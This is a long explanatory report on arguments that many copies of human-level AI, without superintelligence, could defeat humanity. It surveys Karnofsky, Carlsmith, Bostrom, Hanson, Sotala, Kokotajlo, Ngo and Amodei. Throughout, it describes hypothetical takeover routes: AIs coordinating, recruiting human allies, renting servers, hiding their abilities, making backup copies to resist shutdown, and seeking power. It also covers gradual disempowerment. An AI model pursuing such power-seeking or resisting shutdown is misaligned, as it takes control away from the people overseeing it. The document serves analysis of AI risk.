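# Arguments that human-level AI, without superintelligence, could defeat humanity

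## The claim, and the terms needed to follow it

Writers on artificial intelligence have long discussed the possibility of a takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. Much of that discussion concerns a machine far cleverer than any person. A more modest argument is that AI systems with only the skills of capable people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they acted together.

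Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave this argument its best-known form in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He asks readers to imagine a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as large as Earth's, who set out to bring down civilisation on Earth using only the Internet. He argues that this would be alarming even if none of them were superhuman geniuses. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

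The other main formulation is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which gives a six-premise argument that humans will permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070. Much of its background concerns agents more intelligent than people, but Carlsmith also says that AI could disempower humanity without reaching the level that others call superintelligence. His definitions of several of the terms below are the most careful available.

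### Models and copies

A modern AI system begins with training, a very large computation that adjusts the numbers inside a program until the program performs well. The result is a trained model, which is essentially a file. To use it, someone loads the file onto computer chips and runs it. Each running instance is a copy, and many copies can run from the same file at once, each on a different task, without repeating the training.

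Training an AI model costs far more than running a copy of it. Karnofsky compares this with Microsoft Windows, which was expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to run on one person's computer. After training, the owner of the chips can use them to run copies of the model. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power that produced the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

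People can't be copied, so a country that wants another million engineers has to wait for a million children to grow up and study. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists unlimited duplication among the advantages of digital minds, and invites readers to imagine a world in which people could be replicated cheaply and perfectly, skills included. It adds that, as a by-product of duplication, copies could have the same goals, and some kinds of AI could share memories.

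Shared goals would make it easier for copies to act together but wouldn't guarantee it. For example, two identical copies that each aim to make their own user rich have the same goal in one sense, but they are competitors.

### Which "human level"?

Carlsmith found writers using "human-level AI" in three ways. Some mean a single system that is, in a generic sense, as intelligent as a human. Others mean a single system that can do anything a given human can do, and must then specify whether they mean an average human, the best human, or any human at all. Carlsmith prefers a third meaning, which refers to a level of automation rather than a single system. At that level, unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers.

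Karnofsky's usage is closest to the idea of matching a given human. His AI has no body, but it can do more or less anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. The rest of this report uses "human-level AI" in this sense.

Carlsmith's preferred standard is much harder to meet in one way, since it covers plumbing and nursing as well as desk work and requires machines to do the work more cheaply than people, but easier in another, because a collection of specialised machines could meet it without any of them being a generalist. Karnofsky's argument needs a generalist, since his story involves copies that do research one month and trade shares or look for security holes the next.

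The remote worker's skill level also matters. Karnofsky suggests that each copy might have skills comparable to those of unusually highly paid people, such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders. It is much less obvious that a hundred million copies of an average office worker could design weapons or break into well-defended computer systems.

Real AI systems are unlikely to match human abilities exactly. Carlsmith notes that they already match or exceed people at mathematical calculation and some games, so a system that equalled people at everything else would still be ahead there. The phrase "human-level AI" works best as a concession for the sake of argument. Karnofsky grants the sceptic that AIs might never become drastically more capable than humans, then asks whether they would still be dangerous.

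### Misaligned and power-seeking

Carlsmith calls an AI system's behaviour misaligned when its designers did not intend it and it arises from a problem with the system's objectives. If a trading program loses money because it misjudged the price of a share, its designers did not intend the loss. Carlsmith does not count this as misalignment, because the program was pursuing the aim its designers had in mind, though badly. He compares this kind of failure to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misalignment to an employee stealing from the company.

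Carlsmith admits that the word "intended" is imprecise. The designers of AlphaGo, an AI system that plays the board game Go, did not foresee its every move, but they did intend it to play well. A harder case is a company that thinks its system is quite likely to try to grab power and releases it anyway. Carlsmith counts the resulting behaviour as unintended, but says that this choice isn't particularly principled.

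Much misaligned behaviour would not threaten humanity as a whole. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that manages an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of them during certain storms. People in the other town might suffer badly, but the system isn't trying to gain power, and engineers can find and fix the fault. If the system hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted when the engineers tried to take it off the grid, it would be power-seeking. Power, in Carlsmith's sense, is roughly anything, such as money, computing power, social influence or control of infrastructure, that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective.

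Carlsmith illustrates this with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, and neither team earned anything for touching the objects. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place as barricades. The seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it. Both teams learned to control the objects because doing so was useful to them. This is slight evidence about advanced AI. Carlsmith points out that the environment was very simple, and that the experimenters weren't trying to discourage the behaviour and seem to have set things up to see whether it would emerge.

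Carlsmith uses a practical working standard for saying that software is "trying" to do something. In his sense, a system plans if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that lead to outcomes that score well by some criterion, or if it does something close enough to this that the description can be used to predict its behaviour. AlphaGo meets this standard, but a thermostat and a ball rolling down a hill do not.

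### Superintelligence, and the kind that the argument leaves out

Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His book distinguishes three forms, and this distinction strongly affects what "without superintelligence" can mean.

Speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Song Chen's reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (2023) quote Bostrom's example of a software emulation of a human brain. If it ran ten thousand times faster than the biological original, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

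A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. It does best on problems that split into parts, which different members can work on at the same time and check separately. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives examples of groups that outperform their members, such as a hospital, which can treat far more kinds of illness than any one of its staff. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a collective improves when it gains members or organises its existing members better.

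Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The usual comparison is with animals. No number of chimpanzees, given any amount of time, would work out how to build a particle collider, and we would be to a quality superintelligence roughly what chimpanzees are to us.

The reading-group post explains the differences with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The post acknowledges that the analogy is a little loose, because adding minds is mostly a way to get faster or better results. Adding minds also helps less than raw speed for some jobs. Someone who thinks ten times faster will find a fact on the Internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at the same time will find it only slightly sooner than one would.

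Several hundred million cooperating copies of a human-level AI, each no smarter than a skilled person, might well be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. When Karnofsky writes that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence, he uses the word to mean capabilities vastly beyond those of humans, such as the ability to invent decisive weapons quickly or make plans no human could imagine. His argument therefore does without quality superintelligence. It is less clear whether it also does without speed superintelligence. His assumption of roughly human capabilities suggests copies that think at roughly human pace, but faster copies would only help his argument, and the same chips could in principle run fewer copies at higher speed, within limits.

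Whether the population would qualify as a collective superintelligence depends on how one reads the definition. Karnofsky puts several hundred million copies at roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. That is far more minds than any company, army or university has. But if humanity as a whole counts as a cognitive system, a workforce a tenth of its size does not vastly outstrip it, at least until the numbers grow. Readers of Bostrom ran into this problem in 2014, in the comments under *Superintelligence 5*. One complained that the threshold seemed to shift with whatever organisations existed. Another replied that Wal-Mart and South Korea already have more general problem-solving ability than any living human, and that Bostrom shows little interest in them because neither is about to become invincible.

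A more damaging worry in the same comments is that adding minds may not add much intelligence. One commenter compared four lists of significant advances and claimed that the number of advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. If so, the growth in the number of scientists led to almost no extra discoveries. He blamed the way science is organised, saying that it cannot absorb most of what it produces. Others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A physicist who works on graphene said that each publishable experiment in his field had become much harder than the last, and doubted that anyone believed a scientific establishment cut back to its size in the 1700s would keep up today's pace.

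This evidence is weak, because the figures came from the commenter's own unpublished count, and counts of "significant" advances depend heavily on who draws up the list. Still, on either explanation, the number of AI copies is a poor measure of their combined power. The problem is worse for some tasks than for others. Research that depends on one insight may gain little from the millionth researcher. Searching a million computer systems for security holes is close to the ideal case, since each copy can search one system without waiting for the others.

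### Could they, and would they?

A takeover requires AI systems that are able to overpower humanity and that also try to do it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, likewise describes the risk as AI that is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. Bostrom's case has the same two parts, as shown in a university seminar's argument map, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. One premise is that a superintelligence could bring any resource on Earth, including humans, under its control. Two theses concern what it would aim for. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's cognitive ability does not settle what its goals are. The instrumental convergence thesis is that power is useful for almost any goal, and so attractive to systems with very different goals.

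Karnofsky's essay considers only whether AI systems could defeat humanity. He asks readers to suppose that humans, "for some weird reason", keep building AI systems that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity, and then considers how the fight would go. He therefore assumes coordination as well as hostility. In a footnote, he reasonably says that AIs would have many ways to coordinate, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other, but he leaves open whether AIs that rival companies built for different purposes would want the same thing. Someone who doubts that they would can accept everything Karnofsky says about the outcome of the fight and still think the fight unlikely.

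Karnofsky thinks the claim should worry people even though it is conditional. He writes that few things could end civilisation if they "tried", and that anyone about to create one should be asking why it wouldn't be dangerous. This is a persuasive reason for caution, but it is much less useful for judging how likely a takeover is. In many countries the armed forces could overthrow the government, but in most years they don't. However, soldiers share most of their values with the people they protect, and whether AI systems would do so is disputed.

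Carlsmith addresses both questions. His middle premises concern whether the AI systems people build and release would seek power in unintended ways, and his fifth concerns whether that power-seeking would grow until humanity permanently lost control.

He also gives a reason to think that the two questions are connected. Most people do not devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, because it takes enormous effort and the chance of success is tiny, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Their values are the same in both cases, and only the difficulty of gaining power has changed. If AI systems resemble people in this respect, a system with no realistic way to win will have little reason to try, and its good behaviour is weak evidence about what it would do once winning became easy.

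## Where the idea came from

The older and better-known line of thought is about a single machine that becomes far cleverer than people. In a 1951 talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the computing pioneer Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip us, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good described the best-known mechanism in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at such activities could design a better machine than we could. That machine could design a better one still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

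Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added an account of how such a machine would use its lead. He wrote of "cognitive superpowers", and Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes lists what they would let an AI system do. The system could improve its own design, break into software across the world, manipulate people, get rich quickly, and plan too well for anyone to detect and stop it. It could also invent weapons that are cheap to build and strong enough to beat any army. All of these abilities come from superior intellect, and a single copy of the system would be enough to defeat humanity.

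Karnofsky calls the general claim that AI could defeat humanity "unoriginal", and for the version with superintelligence he sends readers to Bostrom and the blog Wait But Why. The version without superintelligence has a separate history, much of it in speculation about copying human minds. Karnofsky thanks Carl Shulman, a researcher who wrote about copied minds in 2010, for discussing the essay with him. It is hard to know which of the other works below influenced him.

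### Copying

Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) contains most of the argument's economics. Hanson, who later became an economist at George Mason University, supposed that AI might prove so hard to design that engineers would copy human brains into computers first. An "upload" is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to respond as that person would. He compared making one to moving an old program onto a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. Engineers could likewise copy a brain without understanding it, so nobody would know how to make an upload much wiser than the original person. It could run faster, but otherwise it would have ordinary human abilities and motives.

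Hanson argued that copying uploads would drive down wages. He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is willing to be copied as long as the copy can earn enough to make its life worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school, and it can borrow money to buy its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. As long as wages stay above the lawyer's minimum, another copy is worth making. A few uploads who think this way would be enough to push the pay of all contract lawyers down to about the lowest wage any of those uploads would accept. Many of the previous contract lawyers would lose their jobs, and copies of one upload would make up a large fraction of all contract lawyers. Hanson thought that copies of the first few dozen uploads might eventually fill almost every kind of job.

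He also expected a large workforce of copies to have less diversity of thought, which would be a handicap in creative trades. But he suggested that standardised workers might be an advantage in contract law, because clients would know what they were getting.

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) extended the analysis from uploads to AI and estimated how many copies of itself a digital mind could run on hacked computers. Sotala was then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He started with botnets, networks of home computers that criminals secretly control, and took the largest published estimate of their size, 350,000 machines. He assumed that home computers would become a hundred times more powerful and that each copy would need ten trillion arithmetic operations per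 second. On those assumptions, the hacked machines could run about 12,000 copies.

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies is more than ten thousand times larger, mainly because he starts with the computers that trained the AI, using cost estimates from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. His AI doesn't need to steal anything to become numerous, because its developer already has the hardware and a commercial reason to run many copies on it. Twelve thousand skilled criminals would be a serious problem for the police, but several hundred million skilled workers would be comparable to the labour force of a continent.

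### Acting together

Hanson considered whether uploads would take over by force and thought it unlikely. He asks what would happen if short people decided tonight to kill all the tall people. They could probably do it if they coordinated, but they would wonder whether blond people would be next, and many have tall friends. Most societies contain groups that could seize power, but these groups rarely try. Hanson notes that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and that slaves and other segregated classes have rebelled. He therefore recommends integrating uploads into ordinary society and warns against treating them as property. In a footnote he extends the argument to AI systems capable of wanting to revolt.

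This is good advice if uploads are like people, but it applies less easily to AI systems. A short person hesitates to kill his neighbours partly because he has friends among them and shares their way of life. An AI system with aims unrelated to anything humans value might lack that restraint, though it could still worry about which group of AIs would be killed next. Companies also own their AI systems and use them as tools, which is close to the treatment Hanson thought unwise.

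Karnofsky also compares AI systems to human rebels but draws the opposite lesson. He writes that in civil wars and revolutions, people can quickly start fighting once they see a chance to coordinate and win. A long peace is therefore weak evidence that a group will stay peaceful. Sotala's paper covers how the AIs would organise in much more detail than Karnofsky's essay.

Sotala begins with the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 explanation of why large groups often fail to pursue goals that all their members share. If a campaign succeeds, everyone benefits, including people who did nothing. One person's effort makes almost no difference to the result, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. Rebellions have this problem in an extreme form, because the first people to rebel are the most likely to die.

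Copies of a digital mind might escape this problem. Sotala suggests that designers could build minds with no self-interest, and that identical minds with the same goals could cooperate without policing each other. He also discusses Shulman's idea of a "superorganism", a group of copied uploads who accept deletion as long as other copies survive, and who could therefore make sacrifices that no human army would accept.

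These are possibilities rather than predictions, and Sotala says that uploads might cooperate no better than people. In that case copying could harm them, because the copies would compete and drive down their own wages. Most of his cooperative advantages also depend on minds being easy to understand and modify, which he treats as an open question.

Sotala's statement of the danger is nevertheless very close to Karnofsky's. He uses "optimization power" to mean an agent's overall ability to achieve its goals, which depends on its allies and resources as well as its intelligence. In his view, the crucial risk is that digital minds as a group will have more of this power than humanity does, and goals very different from ours. A post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) called the broader claim that AIs could have decisive advantages over us the "Decisive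 Advantage Thesis". Sotala also thought that scenarios in which a machine becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours had perhaps received too much attention, because digital minds that developed over years or decades would be dangerous too. He lists the advantages digital minds would have but doesn't describe how they would use them to beat governments and armies.

### Speed

A digital mind can also gain an advantage by running on faster hardware. Sotala points out that even a 10 per cent difference in speed gives the faster mind more than an extra month of thinking each year.

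Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *That Alien Message* (2008), a story about thinking speed in which humans are the fast thinkers. The stars begin to flicker once a second, and scientists discover that the flickers encode pictures of another universe. Each picture takes about six weeks to arrive, and the next one comes ten years later. By the third, physicists have worked out much of the other universe's physics. Over the following millennia, people realise that slow and rather dim aliens are trying to teach them the word "rock", and that our own universe is probably a simulation on the aliens' computer.

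The humans hide how clever they are and plan their escape. They persuade the aliens to connect them to the aliens' Internet, break into computers there, and steal money. They pay a gullible alien with some of it to mix the contents of vials that arrive by post, which produces tiny machines that build better machines. This takes three alien days, or half a billion years for the humans, so the humans think roughly sixty billion times faster than the aliens.

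Yudkowsky was writing about superintelligence and argued that an ideal reasoner could learn far more from a little evidence than Einstein did. But his story puts readers in the AI's position, where they can work out how minds without bodies could affect the world through a network connection, some money and a few people who will run errands. Karnofsky's AIs use similar methods when they recruit human allies and get them to rent servers.

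The story is much weaker evidence about human-level AI. Yudkowsky gives his humans an average IQ of 140, and near the end he says that they beat the aliens because they were smarter as well as faster. They also have an enormous speed advantage, and they win with a technology that nobody has built. In Karnofsky's argument, the AIs still have a network connection and hired helpers, but they have roughly human skills and make up the difference by being numerous.

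Speed and numbers are not interchangeable. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction *f* of a job can be split among *n* processors, and the rest has to happen in sequence, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

For example, if 95 per cent of a job can be split, a hundred processors finish it about 17 times sooner than one, but a hundred million finish it only 20 times sooner, because the remaining 5 per cent still takes as long. The same arithmetic applies to copies of a mind. A mind that thinks a hundred times faster, however, speeds up every step of its thinking, including the steps that must happen in order. Sotala also gives the usual reply, that extra processors let people tackle bigger problems in the same time even when they can't finish a small one much sooner. A hundred million copies might not complete one weapons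 project very quickly, but they could work on many projects at once.

### Winning from a small advantage

The idea also came from military history. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, thought that people he talked to had a simplistic model of military takeover, in which a conqueror needs more power than the rest of the world combined. His AI Impacts post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) offered three counterexamples. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and within about two years his side had taken the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro attacked the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand men, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513.

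Kokotajlo argues that none of these men had an overwhelming advantage in technology. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. All three were better than their opponents at strategy and diplomacy, probably because the Spanish and Portuguese had practised this sort of conquest elsewhere. The three men knew little about the places they attacked, and they often fought their own side. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his, which the governor had sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo concludes that AI systems could take over without godlike technology or being united, if they were somewhat better than their opponents at planning and persuasion.

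Matthew Barnett objected in the comments that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox and other European illnesses killed huge numbers of people in the Americas, and the deaths of the Inca emperor and his heir set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett added that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had similar or weaker technology than the Aztecs and Incas. Africans had immunity to Old World diseases. If disease explains the conquests, they are weak evidence of what slightly better planners could do.

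Kokotajlo replied that plague played no part in Afonso's success, and that the Spaniards would still have faced vastly larger populations even if nine in ten people had died. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses. He also thought Afonso was a weak example, because Afonso took trading ports rather than whole civilisations. Kokotajlo added a caveat to his post, that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three long histories of the period and said his original claims were correct.

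Cortés and his few hundred men defeated the Aztec empire by recruiting one large army to fight another, so the war is not a precedent for a tiny force beating an empire by itself. Kokotajlo's own summary of the final assault on the Aztec capital gives Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Kokotajlo applies this to AI, suggesting that a takeover might look like a war between two groups of humans in which one side has AI advisers, who end up in charge.

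Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on the disputed part of this history. Kokotajlo's argument requires AIs that are somewhat more cunning than their opponents, or at least better equipped, while Karnofsky's relies on the number of AIs. The lesson about allies supports Karnofsky's argument however the dispute is resolved, because his AIs also need people to rent buildings, sign contracts and, in some versions, lend them an army.

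### A second species

In the same year Richard Ngo published *AGI safety from first principles*, a long report on the case for worrying about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Ngo observes that humans control the world to a greater extent than any other species because our intelligence lets us coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If we build AIs that become better than us at those things and don't want to obey us, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

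Ngo breaks this "second species" argument into four claims: we will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, they will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with ours, and the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future. He says there is a significant chance of all this happening without a concerted effort to prevent it.

His first claim is that AI will be superintelligent, and Karnofsky's argument does without it. The comparison with other species doesn't obviously need it either. One human alone in a forest has little power over the chimpanzees there, and people dominate chimpanzees because millions of us cooperate and build on each other's work. A large enough population of human-level AIs could dominate us in the same way. But every human is also much cleverer than every chimpanzee, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two advantages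 explains our dominance. Carlsmith, who likes the argument as a quick way to explain AI risk, admits in a later essay that it is "very far from airtight logic".

Ngo expected replication, and AIs learning from one another, to matter during the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. He therefore saw a population of AIs as a stage on the way to something cleverer, whereas Karnofsky sees it as already dangerous. In the part of his report on control, Ngo considered both a single AI that seizes power through technological breakthroughs and several misaligned AIs that gradually gain influence until they are stronger than humans and the AIs that remain on our side. In an earlier post, *AGIs as collectives*, he asked whether a collective might be safer than a single AGI, because developers could deploy it in more constrained ways.

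Most parts of the argument existed by 2022. Hanson had described a population of copies, Sotala a group more powerful than humanity, and Kokotajlo a conquest without godlike technology. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which Karnofsky cites, had described AI systems throughout the economy turning against people together. That year, Karnofsky combined these ideas into an argument that did not need superintelligence, and estimated how many copies an AI developer could run. Later in 2022, Cotra published a scenario in which the takeover begins inside an AI company.

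### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used a similar image in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he wrote that powerful AI would resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Like Karnofsky, he reasoned that the computers used to train such an AI could afterwards run a great many copies of it. He put the number in the millions. The copies could work separately or together, and they could do anything a person can do through a computer.

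Amodei introduced the image for an optimistic purpose, in an essay mostly about curing diseases and reducing poverty. He argued that even a country of geniuses would have to wait for cells to grow and clinical trials to finish, which is another example of Amdahl's law.

Amodei turned the image into a warning in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He asks what a national security adviser should think if a country of 50 million people suddenly appeared, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to work about ten times faster than the rest of us. His worries include that the country might be hostile, that terrorists might use its skills, and that a dictator or a company might use it to seize power. His view of the danger from a hostile country is close to Karnofsky's. He thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, though he doesn't think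 that AI systems are bound to make that choice.

Amodei and Karnofsky make very different assumptions about ability. Each of Amodei's citizens is smarter than the best human experts in most fields and thinks much faster, so his country has the advantage in intellect and speed as well as numbers. That may be a better forecast of the AI systems that companies are trying to build. It is also easier to reject, because someone who doubts that AI will outdo Nobel Prize winners can dismiss Amodei's country without answering Karnofsky's argument.

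## What would count as defeating humanity

Amodei writes about taking over the world, Karnofsky about defeat and Carlsmith about disempowerment. These terms can refer to different outcomes, and how capable the AIs need to be depends on which one a writer means. For example, an AI system that could kill a hundred million people might be unable to govern the survivors, and AI systems might govern everybody without having killed anyone.

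### What the definitions require

The Cold Takes essay deliberately defines defeat in literal terms, as AIs being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Karnofsky says he doesn't mean that AIs might "subtly manipulate us" or leave us less informed. He accepts that AI might also cause mass unemployment or spread propaganda, but says that if those were the biggest dangers, he would probably still be working to help people in low-income countries. Civilisation has survived world wars without seeming close to collapse, so he saves his speculative worrying for threats that could matter for billions of years.

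The word "everyone" makes this a demanding standard. If AIs conquered every other continent but Australians stayed free, the AIs would not quite have defeated humanity.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* sets a lower bar in one respect, because it requires only that nearly all humans lose power. Nobody has to die, and a few people could remain free on an island. But the loss must be permanent. AIs that enslaved everyone for ten years and then broke down would have defeated humanity in Karnofsky's sense without disempowering it in Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's argument also specifies misaligned power-seeking as the cause, so it leaves out a dictator who uses obedient AI to enslave everyone else. He has a separate premise for smaller disasters, in which power-seeking AIs do more than a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the damage from six Hurricane Katrinas. He says there is a very big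 difference between that and the disempowerment of humanity.

A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, is a lead large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. An actor could hold this advantage and never use it. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the advantage depends on the opposition. A technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, because a ruler may also need to be safe from existing and future attacks. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and could have destroyed Soviet cities, but it is far from clear that it could have occupied and governed the Soviet Union.

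In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala proposed a lower bar, the "major strategic advantage". An AI has one if its advantages are "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". A catastrophe in this sense might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more.

Sotala wanted a term covering AIs that attack too early and fail. If two AIs are each preparing to take over, the longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first. Either might therefore attack with a slim chance of success if it expected its chances to get worse. Another AI might not want to rule, but only to have enough freedom to protect itself from stronger AIs. Such attacks could kill hundreds of millions of people without leaving any AI in charge.

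### Power to and power over

Most of this literature is about whether AIs could gain a great deal of power, on the assumption that humans would lose power as a result. The philosopher Adam Bales examines that assumption in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), a paper accepted by *The Philosophical Quarterly*.

Bales calls power in Carlsmith's sense "power-to", the power to achieve things, and points out that one party can gain it without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, but the patients gain too. "Power-over" is the ability to make others do things they wouldn't otherwise do. When it is illegitimate, one party's gain is always another's loss. An argument that AIs will gain power, and that humans will therefore lose it, uses "power" in the first sense and then in the second. To repair it, a writer has to explain why AIs would use their abilities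 to control people or take things that people need.

Bales then separates three kinds of loss. Domination is illegitimate control. A basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they consent to that power and benefit from it. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, including the ability to get food and shelter and form relationships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. Bales sets extinction aside because his subject is power, whereas Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, gives extinction as an example of permanent disempowerment.

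These distinctions help with cases that the other definitions handle badly. The table below applies those definitions to five such cases. The entries are inferences from their wording, and some are debatable.

| Case | Karnofsky: defeat | Carlsmith: disempowerment | Bostrom: decisive strategic advantage | Sotala: major strategic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs hold one territory and deter attack | No | No | No | Yes, if they could kill ten million people |
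| Humans live well but decide nothing | Only if AIs keep them there by force | Yes, if permanent | Only if one AI could rule alone | Not necessarily |
| A pandemic kills most people and leaves no AI in control | No | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Several rival AIs rule the world | Yes, if they rule by force | Yes, if permanent | No | Almost certainly |
| Humans slowly lose influence, with no attack | No | Only if AIs sought the power | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

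### Partial victories

The first case comes from Karnofsky's account of how AIs might win. He imagines an "AI headquarters", a property where AIs can safely run servers and factories. It might build up enough weapons and human allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Few people would say that a small country with a strong deterrent has defeated humanity. Karnofsky treats the headquarters as a stage from which AIs would expand until they could go on the offensive.

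Carlsmith considers a similar stalemate. An AI system might have made so many backup copies that destroying them would mean shutting down the Internet, or it might control weapons that make continued fighting too destructive. Humans might then share power with it. This falls short of disempowerment, but he thinks the situation would already be dire, since AIs with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power. Someone could accept the stalemate but reject this prediction about what comes next. Small states with strong deterrents mostly haven't gone on to conquer their neighbours, though unlike AIs, they can't double their populations by buying computers.

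Bales gives an extreme example of how humans could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources, while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. The AIs might leave us alone because they care about us a little, or because we have weapons that would survive a first strike and let us hit back. People on Earth might live well and run their own affairs, but they would have no say in almost everything that happened afterwards.

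Under Karnofsky's definition, AIs that shot down every rocket that tried to leave Earth would have defeated us, because they would be forcibly containing us. If nobody ever tried to leave, it is hard to say whether the AIs would have defeated us, although daily life might be exactly the same in both cases. This is partly because he writes that we "could" all suffer these fates, which may describe either what AIs do or what they are able to do. Bales makes a similar distinction between potential and active domination. He thinks sufficiently numerous and capable AIs would plausibly dominate us in the potential sense even if they never used their power, so he concentrates on whether they would use it.

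If a pandemic killed most people, the survivors would still control whatever was left. Sotala would count this as a catastrophe, and Bales would presumably call it incapacitation. If the pandemic killed everyone and the AIs then broke down for lack of maintenance, Karnofsky would count that as defeat. The AIs would have done this without a decisive strategic advantage, since none of them would have achieved world domination.

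Rule by several rival AIs is an easier case. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees have not been helped by the fact that no single person or institution rules the world. He thinks the human position would be tenuous if nearly all of the most capable AI systems were seeking power in unintended ways and also driving most of the world's scientific and economic growth, even if those systems competed fiercely with one another. Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" describes one actor's lead over all others, so someone who looked only for that would miss this case.

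### Losing without a fight

People may also lose influence with no attack at all, a process usually called gradual disempowerment. *Human empowerment in an AI society* describes how this might happen. Institutions have to look after people partly because they need people's participation. When machines can do the same work more competitively, an institution can grow whether or not humans flourish. Companies and governments come under pressure to use fewer humans, and those that refuse lose out to rivals.

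*Takeover Not Required*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay that gives its author's views rather than the institute's, compares two investment firms that use equally powerful AIs to choose trades. One has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it, and the other simply follows the AI's recommendations. If the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. The essay claims that AIs will not need to seize important systems because people will willingly hand those systems over.

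"Takeover" is therefore a misleading word for this process, since it suggests an aggressive act that someone could notice and resist. The essay also argues that the systems would be very hard to take back. If AI lets a hospital save two hundred patients a week instead of one hundred, removing it would mean letting a hundred more people die each week. Similarly, when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government briefly considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and the country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights.

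A tribute to an inventor is a poor guide to what people would do in an emergency, as the essay partly concedes. In early 2020 many governments closed schools, offices and borders at enormous cost, because enough people believed the threat was real. It is unclear whether people would believe in a threat from AI early enough.

MIRI's essay is about superintelligence, and some of it doesn't apply to human-level AI. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make plans that no human can understand, but human-level AIs could presumably explain their plans about as well as human experts do. The example of the two firms still applies well, because it only requires an AI that trades better than people and a firm that wants to save time.

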